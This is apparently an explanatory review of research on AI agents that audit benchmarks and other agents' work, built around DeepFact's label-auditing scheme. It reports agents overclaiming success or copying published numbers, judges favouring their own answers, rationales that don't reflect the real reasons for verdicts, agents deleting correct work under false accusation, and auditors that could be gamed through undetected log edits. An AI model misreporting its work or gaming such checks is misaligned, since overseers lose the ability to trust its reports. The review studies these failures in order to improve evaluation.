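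*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, notes a similar gap for BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The survey warns that this approach doesn't carry over to long reports with many claims. New items are easiest to add where checking is easy, so a benchmark that grew this way could end up with fewer of the claims that most need an expert to check them.

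### What reading can't settle

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers work like expert literature reviewers. The verifiers can find and compare published results, but they can't run an experiment or simulation when those results are missing or conflict.

One report in the benchmark called reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The expert found recent reviews that praised its flexibility and others that still described older search methods as the state of the art. There were few direct comparisons, so the expert marked the claim inconclusive. A stronger verifier might find another review or two, but "inconclusive" is the right label until someone settles the question by running the competing methods on the same projects.

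## How have agents done as auditors in other evaluations?

DeepFact's agents audit claims about published research, where the decisive evidence may be in a paper no verifier has opened or may require an experiment nobody has run. In other evaluations, most of the evidence agents need for an audit is already recorded. Some of these agents check another agent's work against the record of what it did, and others look for faults in a benchmark's files.

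Both jobs can require more than reading an answer and grading it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge with a fixed context from an agent that acts as a judge. The fixed-context judge receives an answer with some supporting material and returns a verdict. The agent runs checks, such as opening a file, running a program or looking up a source, and uses the results in its verdict. Asking a model the same question several times and counting votes doesn't make it an agent in this sense.

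A judge with a fixed context may lack two kinds of evidence. One is the state of the system the agent worked on. If an agent reports that it saved a file, the judge has to check the folder to know whether it did. The other is outside facts, such as whether a drug dose matches current guidance. You et al. also compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks focus on which answers people prefer, so the agents may have had little missing evidence to find.

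### Checking a report against the logs

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. One paper, for example, reports 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The agent had to run that experiment and get a number close to the published one. It then reported what it ran, what it measured and whether it reproduced the result.

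The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the report as a set of unverified claims. It traces each number to the command that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. If the logs aren't enough to verify a claim, the auditor writes a script and recalculates the score from the saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. If it finds a serious breach, such as a number copied from the paper, the grading code sets the run's score to zero.

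The agents claimed success in 128 runs, while the auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. The auditor confirmed fewer successes than MiniMax-M2.7 claimed (10 against 43) but more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed (27 against 19), so at least eight of DeepSeek's successful runs came without a claim of success.

Three people also graded all 396 runs that had started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's grades. The auditor's confirmations matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where

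F1 = 2 × (runs that both confirmed) / (auditor's confirmations + people's confirmations)

If the human graders confirmed 73 runs, as the auditor did, then both confirmed about 60 of the same runs, and each confirmed about 13 that the other did not. But the F1 would also be 0.82 if the humans confirmed about 51 runs and the auditor was too lenient, or if they confirmed about 105 and it was too strict. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report which way it erred. Only one person graded each run, so it is also unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

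This audit mostly consolidates the benchmark, because it works out what the existing runs support. The recalculated scores are new evidence, but they come from outputs the agents had already saved. The auditor could not explain why 76 runs carried out the right experiment and still missed the target. The cause could be random variation, different hardware, a mistake by the agent or an error in the paper, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out. An agent could also edit its own logs, and the system has no check that would detect this.

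### A second judge that can only cancel points

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gave its auditor a much narrower job. It tested 42 models on 233 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, and used a language model to judge the tasks that a program couldn't fully score. In a pilot, this judge sometimes awarded points for an empty output or a run in which the agent had done nothing of substance.

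Liu and colleagues therefore wrote rules that pick out suspicious scores and send them to a second judge from a different model family. The first judge works from a summary of the run, while the second receives the complete record, the finished files, and the first judge's score and reasons. The second judge can keep the score or set it to zero.

The second judge cancelled 143 scores across 9,218 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate among scores from the first judge is higher, because the total includes tasks that a program scored. This process only consolidates the benchmark, since the second judge can remove credit that the evidence doesn't support but can't raise a score that is too low or reduce one that is partly deserved. It also reviews only the runs that the rules select, so a run that produced all the expected files and a plausible wrong answer might never reach it.

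### Finding the step where a search went wrong

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can explain a failure and propose a repair. They collected 1,243 runs in which search agents gave a wrong answer. The average run has 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words), mostly text from search results and web pages. For each run, an annotator marked the earliest step that established the error, chose its cause from six categories, and described what the agent should have done instead.

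Suppose a question asks for an engineer who designed a certain bridge and also wrote a cookbook. At step 12 the agent settles on a candidate without checking whether that person wrote a cookbook, and at step 60 it gives a confident wrong answer. The auditor should trace the error to step 12, although it is much easier to see at the end.

The auditor is told that the answer is wrong, but it doesn't get the right answer or web access. SearchAuditor has the same model examine the run in three ways. The first pass reads the run as a whole. The second takes each condition in the question that lacks support and looks for the point where the agent moved on without checking it. The third works forward from the start. An adjudicator then compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected step. As in AgentAuditor, the adjudicator weighs the evidence instead of counting votes,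 so it can accept a conclusion found in only one report.

With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor chose a step within the annotator's accepted range in 58.7% of runs, compared with 51.9% for the best alternative. For a full pass, it also had to name the right cause and propose a repair that met all the annotator's requirements. It did this in 32.3% of runs, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative.

Even the better system therefore failed to give a complete diagnosis about two times in three. These were also favourable cases, because Liang and colleagues kept only failures that a person could explain from the record. However, some of the diagnoses counted as wrong may be defensible, because only one annotator labelled each run, starting from a language model's suggestions.

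The repairs were still useful. Liang and colleagues used SearchAuditor's repairs to resume the agent Kimi-K2.6's failed runs on LiveBrowseComp, a set of search questions, and its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1%. However, selecting the failed runs required knowing which answers were wrong, and a second attempt might have fixed a few of them without any advice. The auditor only consolidated what was in the record, but its advice led the agent to run new searches, which produced correct answers that were not in the first runs.

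### Comparing the parts of a task

Agents can also audit the benchmark itself rather than the systems tested on it. An agent task usually has instructions, a reference solution, a grading program and a computing environment. Each part can look sound to a reviewer even when it contradicts another part.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which looks for such contradictions by giving a language model all four parts in one prompt and asking for faults with supporting evidence. One task came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. Its instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading program looked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

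Annotators and nine subject experts had already reviewed ScienceAgentBench when Tu and colleagues reported 12 faults in it. The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12. Later corrections raised the scores of some model set-ups and lowered those of others.

BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a better test of how many faults BenchGuard misses. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separate faults. Phylo, which employs some of BenchGuard's authors, published the revised tasks. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of the 24 faults, and five models together found 20.

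The pooled figure is a ceiling, like the pair ceiling, because it counts a fault as found if any of the five models flagged it. The models raised 383 flags, and someone still has to decide which are real. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 flags that matched none of the known faults and considered 24 of them strong. Those 24 pointed to only five distinct problems. The sorting took less than an hour, and running the five models cost less than $15.

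All five models caught one problem that the experts had not marked. The reference program dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suggest that the experts overlooked this because the program's author had a good reason for dropping the samples. The auditor had only the files, as an agent taking the test would.

Using BenchGuard's flags to make a benchmark's existing parts agree consolidates the benchmark. BenchGuard can also use new evidence from the programs that agents wrote when they attempted the tasks. With these programs, GPT-5.4 identified 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench faults, up from 7 without them, but the results on BixBench were mixed.

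### How many of the flags are right?

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, audited benchmarks on a much larger scale. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that can search a benchmark's files and run commands. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, for about 60 cents each, and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. A fault is major if even a specialist couldn't reliably work out from the instructions what the grader will accept, or if the grader checks the wrong thing.

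One flagged question, from the MMMU-Pro benchmark, shows an Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace. The auditor objected that Fra Angelico painted it for a convent in Florence, and a human reviewer agreed.

People reviewed a small sample of the flags:

| Flags reviewed | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
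|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults in 12 prominent benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults in the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, with records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

If 73% of the major flags were right across all the benchmarks, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault, not 25.7%. But the 12 benchmarks in the sample include none from medicine or AI safety, where the auditor flagged more than 40% of tasks, so the share of tasks with a major fault is least certain in those two fields.

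Auto Benchmark Audit also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed, and came close on three more. On BixBench, using the same model as BenchGuard's best result, it identified 15 of the 24 faults and BenchGuard identified 13, a difference too small to mean much.

Auto Benchmark Audit may also have missed faults in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the audit reported major faults in only 12% and minor ones in another 19%. It may have found some of the serious problems and underrated them.

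Those SWE-Bench Pro results came from the benchmark's files alone. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor records of agents' attempts and the test results, which raised the share of tasks with a major flag by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Of the major faults the auditor reported from the records, it had rated only about half as major from the files alone. A record can show, for instance, that a test rejected a program that followed the instructions.

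### Did the rankings change?

Wang and colleagues recalculated public rankings without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task with a major or minor fault raised the average score by almost 10 points. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight.

Those moves reflect small differences in score. After the removal, the systems in 4th to 15th place all scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, a gap of about four tasks at most. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems in the top 15 moved by no more than two places. The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2 changed more. Removing tasks with major or minor faults left the leader in first place but dropped another system from fourth to tenth.

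Removing tasks consolidates a benchmark, and it can raise scores even if the auditor is wrong. Agents fail hard tasks as well as faulty ones, so an auditor that mistook difficulty for a fault would produce a similar increase. Wang and colleagues found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it was not just marking failures. A stronger check would be to remove equally difficult tasks that the auditor had not flagged and see how much scores rose.

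The auditor also suggests a fix for each fault. Repairing the faulty tasks would keep more of the benchmark than deleting them, but agents might have to attempt the repaired versions again.

### Corrections that need new answers

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases, and repaired faults where possible. People did more of the work in this audit. Xiao and Cai traced reference answers to their sources and ran the benchmarks' programs, and models helped interpret the texts.

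In one set of tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading an amount. When a model answered $259,487.13 and the reference answer was $259,487, the program read the model's answer as almost $26 million and rejected it. Fixing the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

A second tax benchmark had wrong reference answers because its program did not follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative result. Correcting this changed 27 of 300 reference answers and narrowed a gap between models.

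Both repairs consolidate the benchmark, because researchers can apply them to answers that models have already given. Xiao and Cai separate these repairs from changes that require new answers. For example, one question left out the table of tax rates needed to answer it. Adding the table expands the benchmark slightly, because the question now contains new evidence, and models have to answer the new version from scratch.

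Xiao and Cai also left some problems unresolved. PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting whether an agent's actions broke a policy, has 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. Some labels may be wrong, or the summaries may omit details that distinguished the cases. Xiao and Cai could not tell which, so they did not choose new labels. In another benchmark, they rejected a proposed label change as a false alarm. DeepFact's formula, by contrast, cannot leave a label unresolved.

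### Faults outside the auditor's view

Most of these auditors succeeded by comparing things that the original graders or reviewers had not compared, such as an agent's report and its logs, or a task's instructions and its grading program. This seldom required rare expertise, but the auditors needed access to both items. The judges of office tasks described earlier lacked that access when they had to grade plans without having the correct plan.

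An auditor can still miss a fault if it takes one part of the system for granted. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined the code behind the tools that agents use during a test. The published fault categories of BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit don't mention this code. Across four benchmarks, the paper tested 34 tools that are supposed to change something and confirmed seven defects.

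The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, it receives a message that the change succeeded, but no record changes. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the designers did not tell the agent. The grader treats the message as evidence, so the score measures whether the agent sent the right request, not whether it updated a record. An auditor that read only the agent's messages would see a normal confirmation.

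Bellibatlu and colleagues also planted defects to test their own checking program. None of its 25 flags was a false alarm, but it missed most of the defects. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the program had a rule that covered the defect but had not made a test call that would expose it.

Misses like these are easy to overlook because most human reviewers check only what an auditor flags. Auto Benchmark Audit passed about 59% of its tasks as clean, and its human reviewers checked only a sample of the flags. RECLAIM's graders scored every run, so they could catch both successes the auditor had wrongly rejected and failures it had wrongly confirmed.

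## What goes wrong when agents help set the labels they are scored on?

In DeepFact, one agent can propose a label and another can approve it, and researchers then score both agents against that label. Maintainers take this risk because expert time is scarce. The 400 hours behind the benchmark would cost $12,000 at the $30 an hour that Huang and colleagues paid outside experts. Running DeepFact-Eval on all 944 claims would cost about $1,100.

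The test set figures show a much smaller gap in later rounds. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Time per claim, compared with initial labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial labelling | 621 | 65.5% | 100% |
| Auditing A1 | 361 | 21.1% | 55% |
| Auditing A2 | 247 | 7.7% | 30% |
| Auditing A3 | 182 | 5.7% | 30% |

Even if the experts had spent all 400 hours on the test set, the third audit would have taken only about 23 of them, or roughly $700 of their time. Rechecking the same claims with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 would cost about as much.

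The experts were quick by then because they already knew the reports and the evidence. If a benchmark accepts challenges for years, the same PhD students may not always be available, and their replacements would have to learn the material first. Huang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark mainly with agent auditors, and the difficulty of keeping experienced experts is probably a better reason for that than money.

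### A challenger's score can only go up

When the auditor accepts a proposal, the label changes to match the challenger's answer, and otherwise it stays the same. If a challenger matched *m* of *N* labels before the audit and had *k* proposals accepted, its score goes from *m*/*N* to (*m* + *k*)/*N*, whether or not those proposals were right.

A verifier that made no proposals has no such protection. If the auditor wrongly accepts ten of the challenger's proposals on the 621 test claims, the challenger gains 1.6 points, and a rival that had answered all ten correctly loses 1.6.

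DeepFact-Eval made the proposals in two of the three rounds, and SmolAgents made them in the other. The remaining checkers made none, but Huang and colleagues ranked all the checkers against the final labels.

This is unlikely to explain DeepFact-Eval's whole lead. Running on GPT-4.1, it finished 14.3 points, or 89 claims, ahead of GPT-Researcher. For this to produce that gap, the experts would have had to wrongly accept about 45 proposals, all on claims that GPT-Researcher had judged correctly. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims, whose answers no verifier had influenced. The snippet-based checkers should have had an advantage there, since they tend to reject claims and most of the known-answer claims contain planted errors.

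SmolAgents also influenced the test before anyone had labelled it. It was the automatic checker used in sampling, and claims it flagged as doubtful were more likely to be included. The experts were therefore less likely to see false claims it had passed than false claims it had caught.

The results on other benchmarks are one-sided too. On Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. Rechecking disputed claims raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%. It could not have lowered the estimate, because nobody rechecked the 164 claims on which DeepFact-Eval agreed with the label.

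The circularity is more direct when a model supplies the labels. For one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that a judge matching those 39 labels is only agreeing with another model.

Keeping old versions of a benchmark partly solves this problem. Researchers could score A2 against the labels from before it proposed any changes, much as Zobel rescored each search system without the documents that only it had contributed. The older labels contain more errors, but none that came from A2's proposals. In future rounds, it would be fairer to audit the same number of randomly chosen disputes from every verifier in the ranking.

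### Judges that favour their own answers

An agent auditor may also favour answers like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. Because a judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

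All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so the difference was 0.97 places.

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On the same 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. The models may be responding to a familiar style, or to shared ideas about what makes an answer good. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show how far any of these rankings were from expert opinion.

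Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong may stick with its own answer because it can't see that another one is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average. But on MMLU, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

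Poor judgement could remain a problem even with the best current models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Doing a task and judging it are different skills, but an auditor that can't recognise better work could replace a specialist's correct label with an agent's wrong one.

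Using an auditor from another model family should help if the problem is that the auditor favours a familiar style, but not if it can't tell which answer is right. Even an auditor from a different developer may be too similar to the model it audits. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that judges also favour models that function similarly to them.

Models share many errors, so adding auditors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) combined 32 models on three language-inference tests, with questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. By one measure of how much the models' errors overlapped, the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

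Li and colleagues improved smaller panels of five or seven models by replacing one or two of the strongest with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. A maintainer who simply picks the top few models may therefore get the same opinion several times.

### Rationales that only look strong

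An auditor asked to choose the stronger rationale may choose the better-presented one. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the rankings, after Ansari and colleagues controlled for the writing and judging models. Longer answers may be more complete, but the researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

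Citations can have a similar effect. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that judges may reward answers that look well sourced but don't use evidence any better. It also warns that a judge adjusted to ignore presentation may overcorrect and declare a tie when one answer has more complete support.

A verifier's written rationale may not be the reason for its verdict. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and compared the reasoning before each decision with the justification afterwards. Each model they could compare used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning in at least 20% of dilemmas. Factual claims leave less room for this than moral dilemmas do, but an auditor that reads only the rationale can't tell whether the verifier followed the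 evidence or picked a verdict and then looked for support.

Invented evidence is the easiest of these problems to catch. Before the auditor reads either argument, a program can fetch each cited source and check whether the quoted words appear in it. This would expose a made-up quotation, but not a genuine one that leaves out an important qualification in the next sentence. It would also have missed the error described earlier, in which DeepFact-Eval accurately quoted a paper that had misdescribed another study. The auditor has to read the sources to catch these two kinds of error.

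### Giving way to a false accusation

A challenge to a correct label is a false accusation, and agents often give in to those. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work, either its own or inherited, and is then told that the work caused a later problem.

In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. The agent has files explaining why the setting is correct, but the information needed to settle the question is on another company's system. The agent should leave the setting alone and ask for that information. In the paper's example, the agent deleted the setting even though it had recognised that doing so would take the secure site offline.

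The worst of the 14 models, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding the evidence that supported it. Agents damaged work less often when it came with saved evidence than when they had just finished it themselves, which is a reason to store a rationale with every label.

DeepFact's auditors have an easier job, because a challenger has to supply evidence and the auditor may be able to check it. The experts abandoned only 4 of the 23 correct answers that A1 disputed. Huang and colleagues don't report the equivalent figure for agent auditors.

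How readily models abandon correct answers may depend heavily on the subject. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) pressured older models to change their answers. The models switched from right to wrong 30.1% of the time on questions about cause and effect, compared with 2.1% on mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 also abandoned more correct answers when the criticism sounded authoritative, and it became no more accurate overall. Benchmark maintainers could reduce the effect of tone by putting every proposal into the same neutral format.

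Mao and colleagues added a gate to the software around the agent. The gate used live signals from the run and cut the damage by 74%. A benchmark could use a simpler gate that rejects any proposal that cites no evidence beyond what is already on file.

The stricter rule described earlier, under which a label changes only if a human auditor and an agent auditor both approve, blocks good changes as well as bad ones. In the first round, the experts accepted 80% of A1's correct challenges and 17% of its wrong ones. If an agent auditor had the same acceptance rates and made its mistakes independently, both would approve 64% of correct challenges and 3% of wrong ones. The rule would then produce better labels than expert review alone only if wrong challenges outnumbered correct ones by more than about a tenth.

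The rule should therefore work best in a mature benchmark, where few errors remain and most challenges are wrong. In DeepFact, it helped slightly in the second round and hurt slightly in the third, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Drift and the 5% rule

If the same few agents keep proposing and approving label changes, their errors can accumulate in one direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the term "judge drift" for a benchmark's shift towards the style of one judge when it relies heavily on that judge. An agent's search method could also bias the labels. DeepFact-Eval finds its documents through Google, so labels based on its proposals will tend to reflect the literature that Google returns. A verifier that found better evidence in a clinical-trial registry could then be marked wrong.

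Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan an expert re-audit whenever accumulated updates exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts. If they applied the rule to the test set alone, 31 labels could change before a re-audit. Twelve wrong changes among those 31 could move the gap between a challenger and a rival by 3.9 points, slightly more than the difference between A2 and A3, so a close ranking could flip before experts checked the labels.

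The rule also counts only changes to labels, so an auditor that wrongly rejected every proposal from an unfamiliar verifier would never trigger a re-audit.

The re-audit may be unreliable. About a month after the annotation, the experts reconsidered the ordinary claims after seeing all the agents' verdicts and rationales, and their new decisions matched their old ones 92.7% of the time. Experts might therefore change about 7% of labels even without drift, which is more than the 5% threshold for bringing them back. These experts had also spent three rounds reading the same agents' arguments, so their own views could have drifted in the same direction. It would be better to have specialists who had never seen those arguments relabel a random sample.

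Each release of the benchmark will have a version number and a log of accepted changes, so researchers can compare systems on one frozen version or rescore old answers against a newer one. This won't prevent drift, but outsiders could look for it by checking whether systems that proposed changes rise with each version while the others fall. But the same pattern would appear if those systems were simply better, so outsiders would also need some answers that no verifier had influenced.

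### What hidden claims can't detect

The known-answer claims provide such answers. They are well suited to catching an auditor that accepts challenges too easily, because about 130 of the 143 labels on file are now correct and any challenge to one of those is wrong. They could also reveal an auditor that favours its own answers or is swayed by a polished rationale, but only if it does so on these claims.

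The hidden claims are poorly suited to detecting drift in search habits. Most of them have a known source that settles the claim, so a verifier with narrow search habits can still do well on them. The labels most likely to drift depend on which of several papers a verifier happens to find. An auditor could keep perfect accuracy on the hidden claims while the other 478 test labels gradually shifted towards one verifier's view of the literature.

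The hidden claims can fail to reveal circular scoring for the same reason, since a challenger can gain unearned points on any of those 478 claims. They also cannot reveal an error that every agent shares on an ordinary claim, or a label that was right when the experts wrote it but is now out of date.

Even if all 143 answers were right, meeting the researchers' target of 100% accuracy, the true error rate on similar claims could still be as high as 2%, at the 95% confidence level. For the 23 sound claims alone, it could be as high as 12%, so an auditor that wrongly rejected one sound claim in ten might well go unnoticed.

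Huang and colleagues also plan to release the test set that contains these claims, so developers could end up training future verifiers on them. Maintainers would need to keep writing new claims, and could broaden the set at the same time by adding more claims that are sound, ordinary disputes that independent specialists have settled, and false challenges to correct labels.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

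All of these checks require human work, so maintainers will want to know how little is enough. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for one common situation. Suppose researchers want to estimate a verifier's accuracy, and they have correct labels for a small random sample of claims and a judge model's labels for a much larger number. They can use the small sample to measure the judge's bias and then subtract it.

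If the verifier scores 88% by the judge's labels, and the small human-labeled sample shows that the judge overstates the verifier's accuracy by 5 points, the corrected estimate is 83%. The correction works on average however biased the judge is, but the researchers need enough human labels to measure the bias precisely.

For each claim, let *s* be 1 if the verifier is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s̃* be the judge's version of the same score. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can make the human labels go further than

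1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times as far as they would without the judge. They then proved that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels.

For example, if a verifier is right 90% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 3 points takes about 384 human labels. Adding labels from a judge that is no more accurate than the verifier can't reduce that number below 192, even if the judge labels a million claims.

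In practice, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, with leading 2024 models as judges, the limit exceeded two only when the judges evaluated a much weaker model. Letting judges express uncertainty instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat.

A judge that often agrees with the truth may still save no work. If a verifier is right on 90% of claims, a judge that approves all its answers will agree with the truth 90% of the time without identifying any of the wrong ones.

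Without the correction, a judge's labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent's labels are 85% accurate. Two verifiers are right on every correctly labelled claim and on some of the mislabelled ones, which gives them true accuracies of 90% and 95%. If only two verdicts are possible, a verifier is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with a label and gets credit when it makes the same mistake as the label. The 90% verifier therefore scores 95%, and the 95% verifier scores 90%. Audit-then-score lets the better verifier dispute those labels, but an agent auditor still has to recognise that the verifier is right.

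The limit of two applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one and people label a random sample. Comparing two rationales may be much easier than searching the literature, and if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. DeepFact also sends its experts to the disputes, where errors are more likely, instead of giving them a random sample. The limit applies only to estimating a verifier's overall accuracy, not to the number of individual labels that an audit can correct.

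Researchers may also need fewer labels if they already know something about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the rates at which a judge approves right and wrong answers in its estimate, and can let those rates vary by type of question. Such an estimate is only as accurate as the researchers' assumptions about those rates.

Finally, the proof assumes the human labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues note that their result applies equally to human annotators who are less accurate than the model under evaluation. DeepFact's experts, who scored 60.8% on the hidden claims before they saw any agent's evidence, would fall into that group.
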